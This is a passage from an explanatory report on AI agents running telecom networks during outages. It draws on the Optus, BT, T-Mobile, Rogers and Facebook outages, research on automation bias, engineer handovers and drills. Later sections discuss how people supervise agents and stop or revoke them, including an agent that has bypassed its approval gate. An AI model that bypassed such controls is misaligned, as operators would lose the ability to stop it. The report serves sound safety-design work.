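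Counting failed calls by region would probably have exposed the fault within about an hour. Suppose 5% of emergency calls in the region normally fail. The chance that at least eight of the next ten fail by coincidence is less than one in 100 million. During the outage, ten calls came in over about 14 minutes on average, though they took longer in the small hours. The counting program doesn't need a language model, but it has to keep running during planned work, when engineers often silence alarms.

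Before Optus noticed the outage, five people told its call centre that their emergency calls were failing, but staff didn't escalate the reports, according to Ground News' *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps*, a digest of press coverage. A software agent that searched every call-centre conversation for "Triple Zero" could have sent all five reports to the network operations centre. There is good reason to escalate even one such report, because five in a day are easy to dismiss among thousands of complaints.

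People outside Optus learned of the outage late, and the information they first received was inaccurate. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement*, Optus sent the department a notice at 2.45 pm and wrote seven minutes later that it had solved the problem and that up to 10 calls might have failed; the department didn't know the full extent until about 3.30 the next afternoon. Both messages had gone to an email address that the department had stopped using a week earlier, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. The department had warned operators of the change but hadn't set up an automatic reply on the old address.

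Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, the department's statement gave three, and Optus eventually said two. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, and it isn't yet established whether a connected call would have saved either person.

In July 2026 ACMA (2026) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where the answering centre takes over. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in total. The court hasn't yet ruled.

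The review blamed the engineers' "lack of care" and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who carried out the upgrade followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and approved, and that the review never examined why the wrong choices had seemed sensible at the time. This criticism is fair, and it also bears on whether software would have done better. A perfectly disciplined agent can still carry out a bad procedure, and it would probably have had the same reason to ignore an alert during maintenance.

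Optus's board accepted all the review's recommendations, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. The review suggested relying on a small crisis team trained to adapt rather than a thick manual of scenarios, and working with Nokia more as a partner on complex matters. It also proposed that customers test Triple Zero on their own phones, although Australian rules direct operators to discourage calls that aren't genuine.

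Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* lists a Senate committee's proposals from September 2026, including a public body to answer emergency calls, reliability standards with substantial penalties, a way to text Triple Zero, and a review of how operators check on callers whose calls failed. The committee also wanted mandatory roaming, so that customers could use another network for ordinary calls and texts when their own was down. Labor senators opposed this, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry. Roaming would make wilting much less disruptive, because customers could still make ordinary calls and send texts, but it would also move millions of extra users to networks that may not have the capacity for them.

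### Sharing out what is left

Wilting is only one of the decisions an agent might face. For each decision, the table separates what an operator can settle beforehand from what needs judgement on the day or someone else's authority.

| Decision | Rule set in advance | Judgement during the outage | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt or keep repairing | Wilt when a mast has lost every link to the core | Partial failures | Regulator sets the duty |
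| Who gets scarce capacity | Emergency calls first | How far to restrict other users | Police or government |
| Which area comes back first | Answering centres, hospitals, places with no other network | Competing needs | Emergency services |
| Whom to alert | First notice at a fixed threshold | Advice to callers | Emergency services, for wider public warnings |
| Who checks on callers | List, text message, phone call | Order of doubtful cases | Police, for visits |

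Technical standards already put emergency calls ahead of ordinary ones, so an agent has no choice to make there. Emergency workers usually come next. Britain and the United States run schemes that give these workers' phones priority when masts are congested, but the workers have to enrol before the emergency.

After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, the City of London Police asked the operator O2 to make room on its network around Aldgate station by cutting off phones without special access. The senior officers coordinating the response had decided against this, partly because they weren't sure that the right people carried phones with that access. The London Assembly's review later found that hundreds of thousands of attempted calls, perhaps more than a million, had failed during the hours of restriction. An agent could apply the same restriction in seconds and would have even less information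 than the police did about who needed a phone. It should do so only when someone with the authority to order it has done so, and the operator must be able to verify who that is.

The number of customers without service is a poor measure for an agent to use when choosing which area to restore first, because some of those customers can still make emergency calls through another network. Communications Alliance (2025), the Australian industry's association, points out that neighbouring masts often cover for a lost one in a town, while a remote place may depend on one or two. Suppose that a failed town mast serves 5,000 people, 95% of whom can reach another network, and a failed remote mast serves 400 people who can't. That leaves 250 people in the town and 400 in the remote area with no way to call for help, so the agent should restore the remote mast first, even though it serves far fewer customers.

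Engineers can write that ranking into a policy and add fixed priorities. The United States' Telecommunications Service Priority programme, for example, assigns restoration levels in advance to the lines of organisations such as hospitals and 911 centres. But a fixed ranking can't account for a bushfire moving towards the town. Emergency services know about the fire, and the operator knows which masts it can repair within the hour, so the two have to talk. Telstra (2026) has proposed a shared plan for major incidents, including recovery priorities, under the Triple Zero Custodian, the office in the Department of Infrastructure that oversees the emergency-call system.

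Operators may also need to agree among themselves on emergency roaming. Australian operators have been testing temporary roaming for disasters, but by August 2026 they hadn't agreed on what would activate it, according to iTnews' *Feds and telcos tell customers 000 camp-on delays can last up to a minute*. Large US mobile operators have had to make roaming arrangements for disasters since the FCC adopted rules in 2022, and Canadian operators signed an emergency roaming agreement that year, after the Rogers outage. An agent can request such help for its own network but has no authority over a competitor's network.

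### Telling the emergency services and the public

When an outage affects emergency calls, Australian operators must send information about it to the answering centre, the emergency services in the affected states, ACMA and other government bodies. The information covers the outage's scale, cause, area and affected services, and estimated times for updates and repair. Operators have to send only what they know at the time, so they don't need to identify the cause first.

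Other countries set firmer deadlines. Under the FCC's 2022 rules, US operators must notify 911 centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that may affect them. Operators generally have two hours to notify the FCC of a major outage. Since 2023, Canada's regulator has required notice of major outages within two hours. Britain's Ofcom requires operators to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available, and in its guidance it asks them to report the most urgent incidents within three hours.

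These deadlines start when an operator becomes aware of the outage. Callers had been failing to get through since the early morning, but Optus would still have met even the American deadline if it had sent its notice to the right address within half an hour of understanding the problem. A notification deadline is therefore of limited use unless operators must also monitor emergency calls closely enough to detect failures.

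The first notice is a good task for an agent. Telstra wants objective triggers for it, and an agent that detected emergency calls failing in one state could notify the answering centre within a minute, while engineers were still looking for the cause. A false alarm would take up some attention, and frequent ones would teach people to ignore the notices. The agent should ask for an acknowledgement and phone someone if none arrives, which would have exposed the wrong email address. It should also leave out any count of failed calls that it can't support, because Optus's figure of "up to 10" was too low by a factor of about 45.

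Advice to the public is harder because it depends on the fault. During the Telstra outage, the company first said that anyone whose emergency call failed should wait up to 90 seconds for their phone to find another network, or use another phone. A few hours later it told people to retry at once, because second attempts were often succeeding. Operators and the government have since run a campaign asking callers to stay on the line for up to 60 seconds. That is sensible general advice, but it would have been wrong for Telstra's customers that morning. An agent could spot from call records that retries were working, but a person should approve the new message, since millions of people may act on it and a correction won't reach them all.

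### Checking on the callers

After a major outage, an Australian operator must check on the people whose emergency calls failed. It texts or phones them and passes those it can't reach to the emergency services, and police may then visit. The Department of Infrastructure's submission describes these stages, and the Senate committee found the process "fragmented".

Telstra's outage shows how much work it can take to check on callers after emergency calls fail. Telstra counted 333 failed or dropped emergency calls on the first evening and had made 639 checks by the following afternoon. By then, 230 people had replied by text that they were safe, and 402 cases had needed a phone call. Telstra referred 170 of those cases to the police. Seven people told Telstra they needed help.

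An agent could do the first stage much faster than staff can, building the list from call records as the failures happened and sending each text within a minute or two. At Optus, someone could have received a message at two in the morning, instead of a check that began after the outage had ended. This stage requires no decision about the repair and disconnects nobody, so an operator has little reason to make the agent wait for approval.

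Contacting the caller can still go wrong. A caller who is hiding from a violent partner may be in danger if the phone lights up or rings, and a reply of "no help needed" may come from the partner. The call record may have no usable number if the phone had no active service. A phone that has camped on another network for emergency calls generally can't receive calls, so someone who doesn't answer may be unconscious or just unreachable.

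With 170 names, the police can't visit everyone at once. An agent could put people who dialled repeatedly, or whose calls dropped after they began to speak, near the top of the list. The police may know that one address has a history of violence, or that an ambulance has already been to another. Privacy rules limit how much of this an operator may see, so the police have to decide the final order.

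## Taking over in the middle of an outage

Most proposals for overseeing agents leave the hardest decisions, such as whether to wilt half-working masts or restart the core, to an engineer. This is safer only if the engineer does better than the agent on a fault the agent couldn't solve. In the earlier rule on acting or asking, a review cut the chance of a wrong action from 5% to 2%, so a 15-minute wait was worthwhile if a mistake would cause more than 500 units of harm. If the review cuts the chance only to 4%, that threshold rises to 1,500 units. If the engineer is no better than the agent, the wait is never worthwhile.

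### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes this job harder. She observed that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and often little support for doing them. Most of the remaining work is to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

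Taking over requires skill at controlling the process and the ability to diagnose what has gone wrong. Both fade without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after months of monitoring. The operator also takes over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Network engineers need to know how the network responds, though they don't need a pilot's manual skill. An engineer who has often restarted core functions by hand has a feel for how long phones take to register again, which a successor who has only read an agent's summaries probably lacks.

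Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If masts lose power one by one and neighbouring masts keep widening their coverage, the coverage map may look almost normal until no spare capacity is left.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that makes decisions better or faster than they do. They can't repeat its reasoning in the time available, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An engineer with two minutes to approve a diagnosis based on thousands of alarms is in much the same position.

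### Experiments on losing the thread

Bainbridge argued mostly from industrial experience. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in 1995 with a car navigation task. Volunteers chose routes with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed and left them to decide alone. Those who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after the failure. They still knew the facts but had a weaker understanding of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to volunteers watching a system work on the problem instead of working on it themselves. Researchers call this effect being "out of the loop", and they call the understanding that people lose "situation awareness".

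Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects the people using it. They counted automation as higher when it covered later stages of a task, which run from gathering information to carrying out a decision, or when it had more authority within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was clearest when automation extended from analysing information to choosing the action.

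On TM Forum's scale, people share the analysis and the decision with the system at Level 3 and hand both over to it at Level 4. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that operators who move to Level 4 should expect better performance in normal operation and worse takeovers during outages. But most of its experiments tested people on simplified tasks they had recently learned, whereas a network engineer may have twenty years of experience.

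Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in a complex workplace. They tested professional operators in a nuclear control room simulator and didn't find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the simulator study had measured situation awareness poorly and might have been too small to detect the effect. That dispute remains open. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, also describe conflicting results from earlier studies on whether partial automation changes the driver's workload at all.

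The evidence that skills fade is a little more direct. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position and recognise instrument failures without the usual automation. Those thinking skills are closer to a network engineer's work than hand flying is.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall, but it suggests that skills can weaken within months.

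### BT, June 2023: a failed switch to the backup

On Sunday 25 June 2023, BT's engineers turned a partial failure of Britain's 999 service into a total one, even though they had no AI agent to distract them. From 6.24 am, call handlers' computers restarted when calls arrived, and some callers were cut off as BT transferred them to the emergency services. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) attributes this to a configuration error in a file on a server.

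According to BT Group's own review, the network team heard about the problem at 6.40, opened an incident at 7.02 and brought in technical specialists at 7.20. BT ran the service on three clusters of servers, each able to carry every 999 call. No alarm had gone off, so the engineers couldn't tell which cluster was faulty. At 7.25 they decided to move all the calls to a separate backup system.

The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) describes an outage in which staff had trouble moving emergency calls to a backup system. They began the transfer at 7.31, but it failed, and they didn't realise this until 7.46. While trying to restore service, they put one of the three clusters back into use, and it turned out to be the faulty one. They moved landline calls to the backup at 8.37 and mobile calls at 8.50.

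| Phase | Time | Length | Effect on callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 6.24–7.31 am | 1 h 7 min | Many calls cut off |
| Denial | 7.31–8.50 am | 1 h 19 min | No calls connected |
| Delay | 8.50 am–4.56 pm | 8 h 6 min | Calls connected, but more slowly |

People made 35 million emergency calls in Britain in 2022, or about 67 a minute. At that rate they would have made about 5,300 calls during the denial phase, though a Sunday morning is probably quieter than average. For the whole incident, BT provisionally counted 11,470 failed calls, and the government counted 9,641 callers who couldn't get through. Ofcom's figures of nearly 14,000 failed attempts by 12,392 callers are probably the best, because they came later and from a formal investigation. The emergency services have not confirmed any serious harm.

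Ofcom blames human error for the failed transfer but adds that BT had documented the instructions poorly and that the team didn't know the process well. The government blames the complexity of the procedure, which BT has since simplified. These explanations are compatible, because while emergency calls were failing, the engineers had to carry out a complicated procedure that they had rarely or never practised. The decision to use the backup was sensible, and the backup restored the service once they reached it.

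Software might well have carried out the transfer more reliably if someone had written the steps correctly and tested them. It could also have placed a test call immediately afterwards, which should have exposed the failure well before 7.46. But neither a person nor an agent could have reliably chosen which cluster to bring back without evidence of which one was healthy.

### T-Mobile, June 2020: the wrong diagnosis

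On 15 June 2020, T-Mobile's engineers carried out a repair as they intended, but for the wrong fault. The FCC's *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020) describes how a fibre link in the south-eastern United States failed at 12.33 pm. T-Mobile had set the wrong priorities for alternative routes while adding new routers, so traffic went to a router that couldn't pass it on, and customers in the Atlanta area lost service.

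The link recovered by itself at 12.45. By then, phones in the area were trying to register again for calls, and a software error kept sending each one back to the server it had last used, which was unavailable. The repeated attempts overloaded the registration system. Customers whose phones couldn't register could still use mobile data but couldn't make ordinary calls.

The engineers knew that a link had failed, that they had just connected a new router and that customers still couldn't make calls. They concluded that the link or the router was still the cause, and shut the link down to move traffic away from it. Because the route priorities were still wrong, this recreated the original failure and set off another rush of registrations.

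According to the FCC, the engineers recognised almost immediately that shutting the link was a mistake, but they couldn't reverse it because their remote management tools used that link. Someone had to reach the equipment in person, which took an hour. Restoring the link then produced another wave of registrations, and by about 3 pm the failures had spread across the country. The FCC also writes that T-Mobile suspected the link or the new router until 3.22 pm, so the engineers may have recognised their mistake well before they understood the fault.

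T-Mobile restored normal service at 12.46 am, more than 12 hours after the link first failed. Of the 134,874 calls to 911 that reached its network, 23,621 (17.5%) failed. The FCC estimates that at least 41% of all calls failed. The outage was still confined to the Atlanta area when the engineers shut the link down, so their misdiagnosis probably helped turn a regional failure into a national one. T-Mobile later agreed to pay about $19.5 million to settle the FCC's investigation, as Thorbecke (2021) reported in *T-Mobile to pay nearly $20 million after outage*.

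An agent looking at the same events could easily have suspected the same link, and engineers who already suspected it would have approved the agent's proposal to shut it down. Approval therefore gives less protection when the agent's explanation is also the first one a person would think of, because reviewers can't catch a mistake they share.

People did better during the recovery. Before anyone had diagnosed the software error, T-Mobile's engineers limited how often phones could retry, added registration capacity, asked another company to hold back incoming calls and restarted overloaded equipment. Together these measures restored the network. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper, argues that designers wrongly treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. T-Mobile's recovery supports that view, as do the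 AT&T and AWS outages, in which engineers had to deal with overloads that remained after they had fixed the original fault.

The BT and T-Mobile outages show that the reviewer's error rate can't be treated as negligible, even among staff who haven't lost skills by relying on an agent. They don't show how often engineers make an outage worse, because regulators investigate failures and rarely write up successful takeovers.

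### When people approve almost everything

Researchers don't seem to have measured how network engineers review proposals from AI agents, and the nearest large body of evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. It published the figure when introducing a feature that handles many of those requests automatically, so it had a commercial reason to present the requests as a burden.

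A reviewer with a high approval rate may still be careful, because most requests may be fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 70. An attentive reviewer might reject all 50 harmful requests and 20 good ones. Someone who rejected 70 at random would stop only about three or four of the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 93%. To tell them apart, an operator has to know which requests were harmful. One way to do this is to include some deliberately bad requests in a drill.

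People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In a separate analysis in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and intervening. That can work well when a programmer can see a mistake and undo it, but it is poorly suited to a core restart.

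Those figures don't show what happens when one person gets more requests in the same period. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied a similar question in 2017, using a medical records system that shows doctors reminders about patients' care. Doctors were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit. Repeated reminders reduced acceptance particularly strongly. An engineer who receives the same warning from an agent on every shift may likewise learn to dismiss it.

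The best recent evidence on whether people notice a wrong diagnosis is again medical. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers deliberately put errors into the advice that half the doctors received for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it "automation bias".

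Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 46%.

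The studies give good reason to expect automation bias in a control room, but none of their percentages can be used to estimate how large it would be there. A network engineer on call may start with no idea of what has happened, whereas a programmer usually set the agent's task and was there when it began. The engineer may also have only the measurements that survived the outage, unlike a radiologist, who has the whole image. These differences make a wrong diagnosis harder to catch in a network. On the other hand, an engineer can run a new test, ask a colleague and see whether service returns.

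### What the engineer needs to know

An engineer who takes over from an agent starts with whatever information the agent passes on. Bainbridge noted that process operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer called during an outage doesn't have that long, so the handover has to provide some of that understanding.

The NGMN Alliance finds that existing frameworks neglect how engineers receive escalations and override agents, and warns that this could lead to inconsistent safety practices. It gives more detail on what agents should tell one another, including the affected services, the evidence, the results of the analysis, the agent's confidence, the risks and the outcome of any action. An engineer needs nearly all of this, plus the evidence against the diagnosis and an estimate of how long there is to decide.

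T-Mobile's outage shows how such a handover could help. The table reconstructs one for about 1 pm, shortly after the link had recovered.

| Part of the handover | What it could have contained |
|---|---|
| Present state | Mobile data is back in Atlanta, but many phones can't register for calls |
| Actions already taken | Staff have been adding routers and changing route priorities; the link recovered without a repair |
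| Evidence for a link fault | Service failed when the link failed |
| Evidence against a link fault | The link has worked since 12.45, but registrations still fail |
| Options | Limit retries, add registration capacity, or shut down the link and risk repeating the 12.33 failure |
| Time left | How soon registration traffic will overload the remaining servers |

The evidence against a link fault is the most useful line in the table, and the one that an agent confident in its diagnosis is most likely to omit. The operator can require the agent to always fill it in with the result of at least one test that could have disproved the diagnosis. The table was written with hindsight, and during the outage an agent might not have known that limiting retries was worth considering.

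The list of the agent's actions should come from the network's logs rather than the agent's memory. It has to include failed and reversed attempts, and anything the agent has started but not finished. If unfinished actions are missing, an engineer might restart a function while the agent is still changing that function's settings. The handover should also show whether the agent has stopped acting, because two uncoordinated repairs could cause a new fault.

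An agent can sometimes estimate the time left from measurements. If registration servers can handle 10,000 requests a second and the load is 7,000 and rising by 100 every minute, they will reach capacity in 30 minutes. An engineer who needs 20 minutes to understand the fault then has 10 minutes to act. The actual time is likely to be shorter, because phones that fail to register try again and make the load grow faster.

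Hospitals offer fairly good evidence that a structured handover helps. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced a standard format for handovers between junior doctors at nine hospitals, along with training and observation, and studied 10,740 admissions. They reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, and that handovers took no longer. The study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training. The doctors also handed over patients at planned times, which is much easier than taking over a failing network.

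The order of the information may also matter, because an engineer who first reads "the link has failed" may interpret everything else to fit. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for instance by having them decide before seeing the advice, but they liked those designs least. For a decision that can wait a few minutes, the agent could show the present state and the evidence, then ask the engineer for a likely cause before showing its own. When hundreds of emergency calls are failing every minute, the delay may do more harm than good.

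### Drills and manual work

BT's failed transfer is a strong argument for drills. Ofcom found in its *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) that the company hadn't clearly defined and tested its procedures for identifying and dealing with such a failure. The government found that BT and the emergency services regularly tested their plans, but often separately, so it recommended an exercise for the whole system. Practising the transfer would probably have exposed the unclear instructions before a real outage, which is useful even if staff later forget some of what they practised.

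A familiar drill can give false reassurance, though. Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in 2013 on emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well when the emergencies occurred as in training, but much less consistently when the emergencies were unexpected. Bainbridge had earlier noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

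Operators can apply this by varying their drills. The agent might give a correct diagnosis in one drill and a plausible but wrong one in the next, while another drill might leave out half the measurements. The engineers shouldn't know beforehand which drill they will get. The operator can then record how long the engineers take to understand the fault, whether they reject the wrong diagnosis and whether their first action helps. These records would also give the operator a better estimate of the reviewer's error rate than any study of doctors.

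Drills are occasional, so engineers also need practice in their everyday work. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Similarly, a network agent could leave a small share of routine faults to people. If a company has 1,000 routine faults a week and 40 engineers, leaving 5% of the faults to them would give each engineer about one a week.

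Manual repairs usually take longer, as they did in the HANA tests. The operator should therefore reserve this practice for faults that affect few customers, or have the engineer diagnose the fault before seeing the agent's diagnosis, while the agent continues with the repair. Both kinds of practice help engineers stay familiar with the tools and with how the network normally behaves, but neither prepares anyone for a national core failure.

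### Warning, staffing and command

An earlier warning gives engineers time to understand a fault before they have to make decisions about it. BT's call handlers noticed the fault 38 minutes before the company opened an incident. An agent could alert an engineer at the first sign of trouble with emergency calls and keep investigating while the engineer reads, so that the engineer already knows the background if the agent escalates the decision. Early warnings will often be unnecessary, so operators should probably reserve them for faults that could affect many people or block emergency calls.

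Engineers can take over from an agent only if someone is free to respond. Roy Chua's forecast that 20 engineers could run a nationwide network is more alarming than it sounds, because only about four would be on duty at a time. A week has 168 hours, and an engineer works perhaps 36 of them after holidays and training, so filling one seat around the clock takes almost five people. In a national outage, the four on duty might have to diagnose the fault, check the agent's proposals, decide whether to wilt masts and answer questions from the emergency services, all at once. Optus's 2023 outage began at 4.05 am and BT's at 6.24 am on a Sunday, when colleagues on call were probably asleep.

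An operator can therefore save on routine staff, but it still needs enough specialists on call and has to test that they can respond within a set maximum time. It also has to plan for long outages. T-Mobile's lasted more than 12 hours, by which time the engineers who best understood the fault would have been tired, and any replacements would have needed their own handover.

Many emergency services and technology companies appoint an incident commander, one named person who directs the response and leaves the repairs to others. The commander assigns tasks, approves risky actions and keeps track of what the team knows. At BT, staff raised the incident's priority at 7.47 and declared a serious incident at 8.20, but the team responsible for civil emergencies didn't hear about it until 8.44. A commander with the authority to call everyone at once could have reduced the delay.

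There is little controlled evidence on how much a commander improves recovery. A commander who accepts the wrong diagnosis can also lead the whole team to follow it. One precaution is to assign an engineer to look for evidence against the current explanation before anyone makes a risky change. At T-Mobile, an engineer in that role might have asked why registrations were still failing even though the link had recovered.

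The commander also has to make sure people outside the company get accurate information. At 2.41 pm, T-Mobile began telling 911 centres that emergency calls were still getting through. It didn't correct this as the outage spread, and contacted the centres again only to tell them the outage was over. An agent could have checked the number of failed 911 calls every few minutes and alerted the commander when the message was no longer accurate.

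## Access, stop controls and manual operation when the network is down

Operators manage most of their equipment remotely, and the commands often travel over the same network that carries customers' calls. An outage can therefore cut engineers off from the equipment they need to repair. It can also cut them off from an agent they are supposed to supervise, so that nobody can approve its repairs or stop it.

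### Rogers: 14 hours to find the cause

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks across the country, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, traces the outage to a filter that staff deleted at 4.43 am while tidying up router configurations. The filter had limited the routing information that some routers passed to the core. Without it, the core routers received more routes than they could handle and crashed within 15 minutes.

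Rogers' management network ran over its core network, so engineers lost remote access to the equipment when the core failed. Technicians had to travel to the routers they couldn't reach remotely. The network operations centre had no backup link from another company. Most staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, which made it hard to assemble a team. An incident manager started a conference call after 47 minutes, but staff didn't reach the operations centre until 2 hours and 7 minutes into the outage. Nearly five hours in, Rogers was sending other operators' SIM cards to remote sites so that its staff could talk to one another.

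Without the routers' error logs, the engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and suspected two of them, so they couldn't easily tell which to reverse. They also looked first at the core routers rather than at the routers flooding them. Once they understood the fault, they let phones back onto the network gradually to avoid a rush of registrations, a precaution Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021. The outage ended at 7 am the next day, 26 hours and 17 minutes after the deletion.

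The loss of access also delayed the warning to the emergency services. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run Canada's 911 networks, and said its NOC had no connectivity before then. Xona Partners reply that the message didn't have to come from the NOC. Rogers's emergency drills before the outage had not exposed the missing backup link or the shortage of working phones.

Xona Partners also conclude that a limit on how many routes the core routers accepted could have prevented the failure. Such a limit has its own risks, as the 2023 Optus outage showed.

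### Facebook: a backup path that failed too

Facebook lost its out-of-band access, a way to reach and control equipment that shouldn't depend on the network being repaired, during an outage on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity on the company's backbone disconnected all of its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained that a bug had kept an audit tool from blocking the command.

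An automatic function then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers were set to withdraw their addresses from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, because that normally meant a local fault. This time every site lost contact at once. The servers were still running, but no one outside could reach them, and many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages also stopped working.

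The out-of-band network was also down, though Facebook didn't explain why in its account. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but defences against intruders slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even by hand. Employees were also locked out of their offices, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, which puts the outage at seven hours. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* puts it at almost six. Facebook didn't say how much of that time its engineers spent getting in.

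Bringing the services back was risky too, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Engineers managed the restart well because they had practised it in drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never simulated the loss of the backbone, so the drills had not prepared them for losing access.

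Facebook's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, argued that stronger everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but each extra hour does more harm on a phone network, where emergency calls may be failing. Some remedies also weaken security very little. *Disaster Recovery Process* (Shultz, 2021), a message to other network engineers, recommends physical keys stored somewhere that the electronic locks don't control, and door systems that still work without the internet.

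### What an agent shares with the network it repairs

An agent in Rogers' control room would have lost contact with the routers just as the engineers did. An agent also needs things that an engineer standing beside a router doesn't, such as a running language model.

| What the agent needs | How an outage can remove it | Fallback | Cost of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Commands travel over the failed core | Links through another operator or a satellite | Rent, equipment and another way in for attackers |
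| Identity systems | Equipment can't reach the login server, so it rejects agents and engineers alike | Emergency accounts stored on the equipment | Passwords to protect, change and audit at every site |
| Language model | The cloud service fails, or the link to it does | A smaller model on the operator's own servers, or fixed scripts | Idle hardware and probably weaker diagnosis |
| Telemetry | Measurements stop or arrive late | Logs on the equipment, test phones in each city | Storage, upkeep and a less complete picture |
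| Power | Batteries run down | Separate batteries and generators for management equipment | Fuel, maintenance and space |

Out-of-band access to a router usually begins with a console server, a small computer wired to the port that an engineer on site would use. A remote engineer connects to the console server through another company's link and types commands to the router. This works even if the router has lost all its routes, as long as the router has power. The method is slow because the engineer usually works on one device at a time, but at Rogers it would probably have let staff read the error logs without travelling.

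The links are cheap compared with a national outage. If each costs $50 a month, connecting 1,000 sites costs $600,000 a year, before equipment and maintenance. Rogers built a separate management network after the outage and bought backup links from other providers, but the cost isn't public. The C$261 million it announced was for splitting the mobile core from the fixed core.

It is harder to make sure the backup is independent. Mauch (2021) pointed out in *Disaster Recovery Process*, the day after Facebook's outage, that most out-of-band systems themselves run over the internet. A competitor's link may also share a duct or power supply with the operator's own network. An operator can look for such overlaps on its maps, but a better test is to block the normal management path during a drill and see whether engineers can still log in, read the logs and change a setting.

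An operator that uses a cloud-hosted model depends on a service it can't repair. During the AWS outage of October 2025, attempts to start new virtual servers in the affected region produced errors for about 14 hours, according to *Cloud outages fast and slow*, a presentation to internet researchers. A local model avoids this dependency, but the operator has to test it separately, since a smaller model may misread faults that the larger one handles well. Fixed scripts are often enough for the first hour, when engineers mostly need to collect logs and see which equipment still responds.

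An agent with access to the out-of-band network could continue its repairs when the main path fails. But if it misread the fault, it could disconnect the engineers' last way in, much as T-Mobile's engineers did in 2020 when they shut down the link that their own tools needed. A cautious arrangement lets the agent read logs over that network and reserves changes for people.

### Pausing, revoking, rolling back and shutting down

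The mildest way to stop an agent is to pause new actions. The approval gate blocks new changes, while changes already under way finish and the agent keeps collecting evidence. The gate should discard any changes waiting in its queue, because they may be out of date by the time an engineer lifts the pause. The AWS outage, for example, began when a delayed program applied an old plan.

Revoking the agent's permissions is stronger because the equipment then rejects the agent's commands, even if the agent has bypassed the gate. Cancelling a login may leave existing sessions open, so the operator has to close those too. An agent that loses access halfway through a change cannot finish or undo it.

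Rollback restores the settings the agent changed but doesn't undo everything those changes caused, as the AT&T outage showed. Before reversing several changes, an engineer has to work out the right order and check whether anyone else has since altered the same settings.

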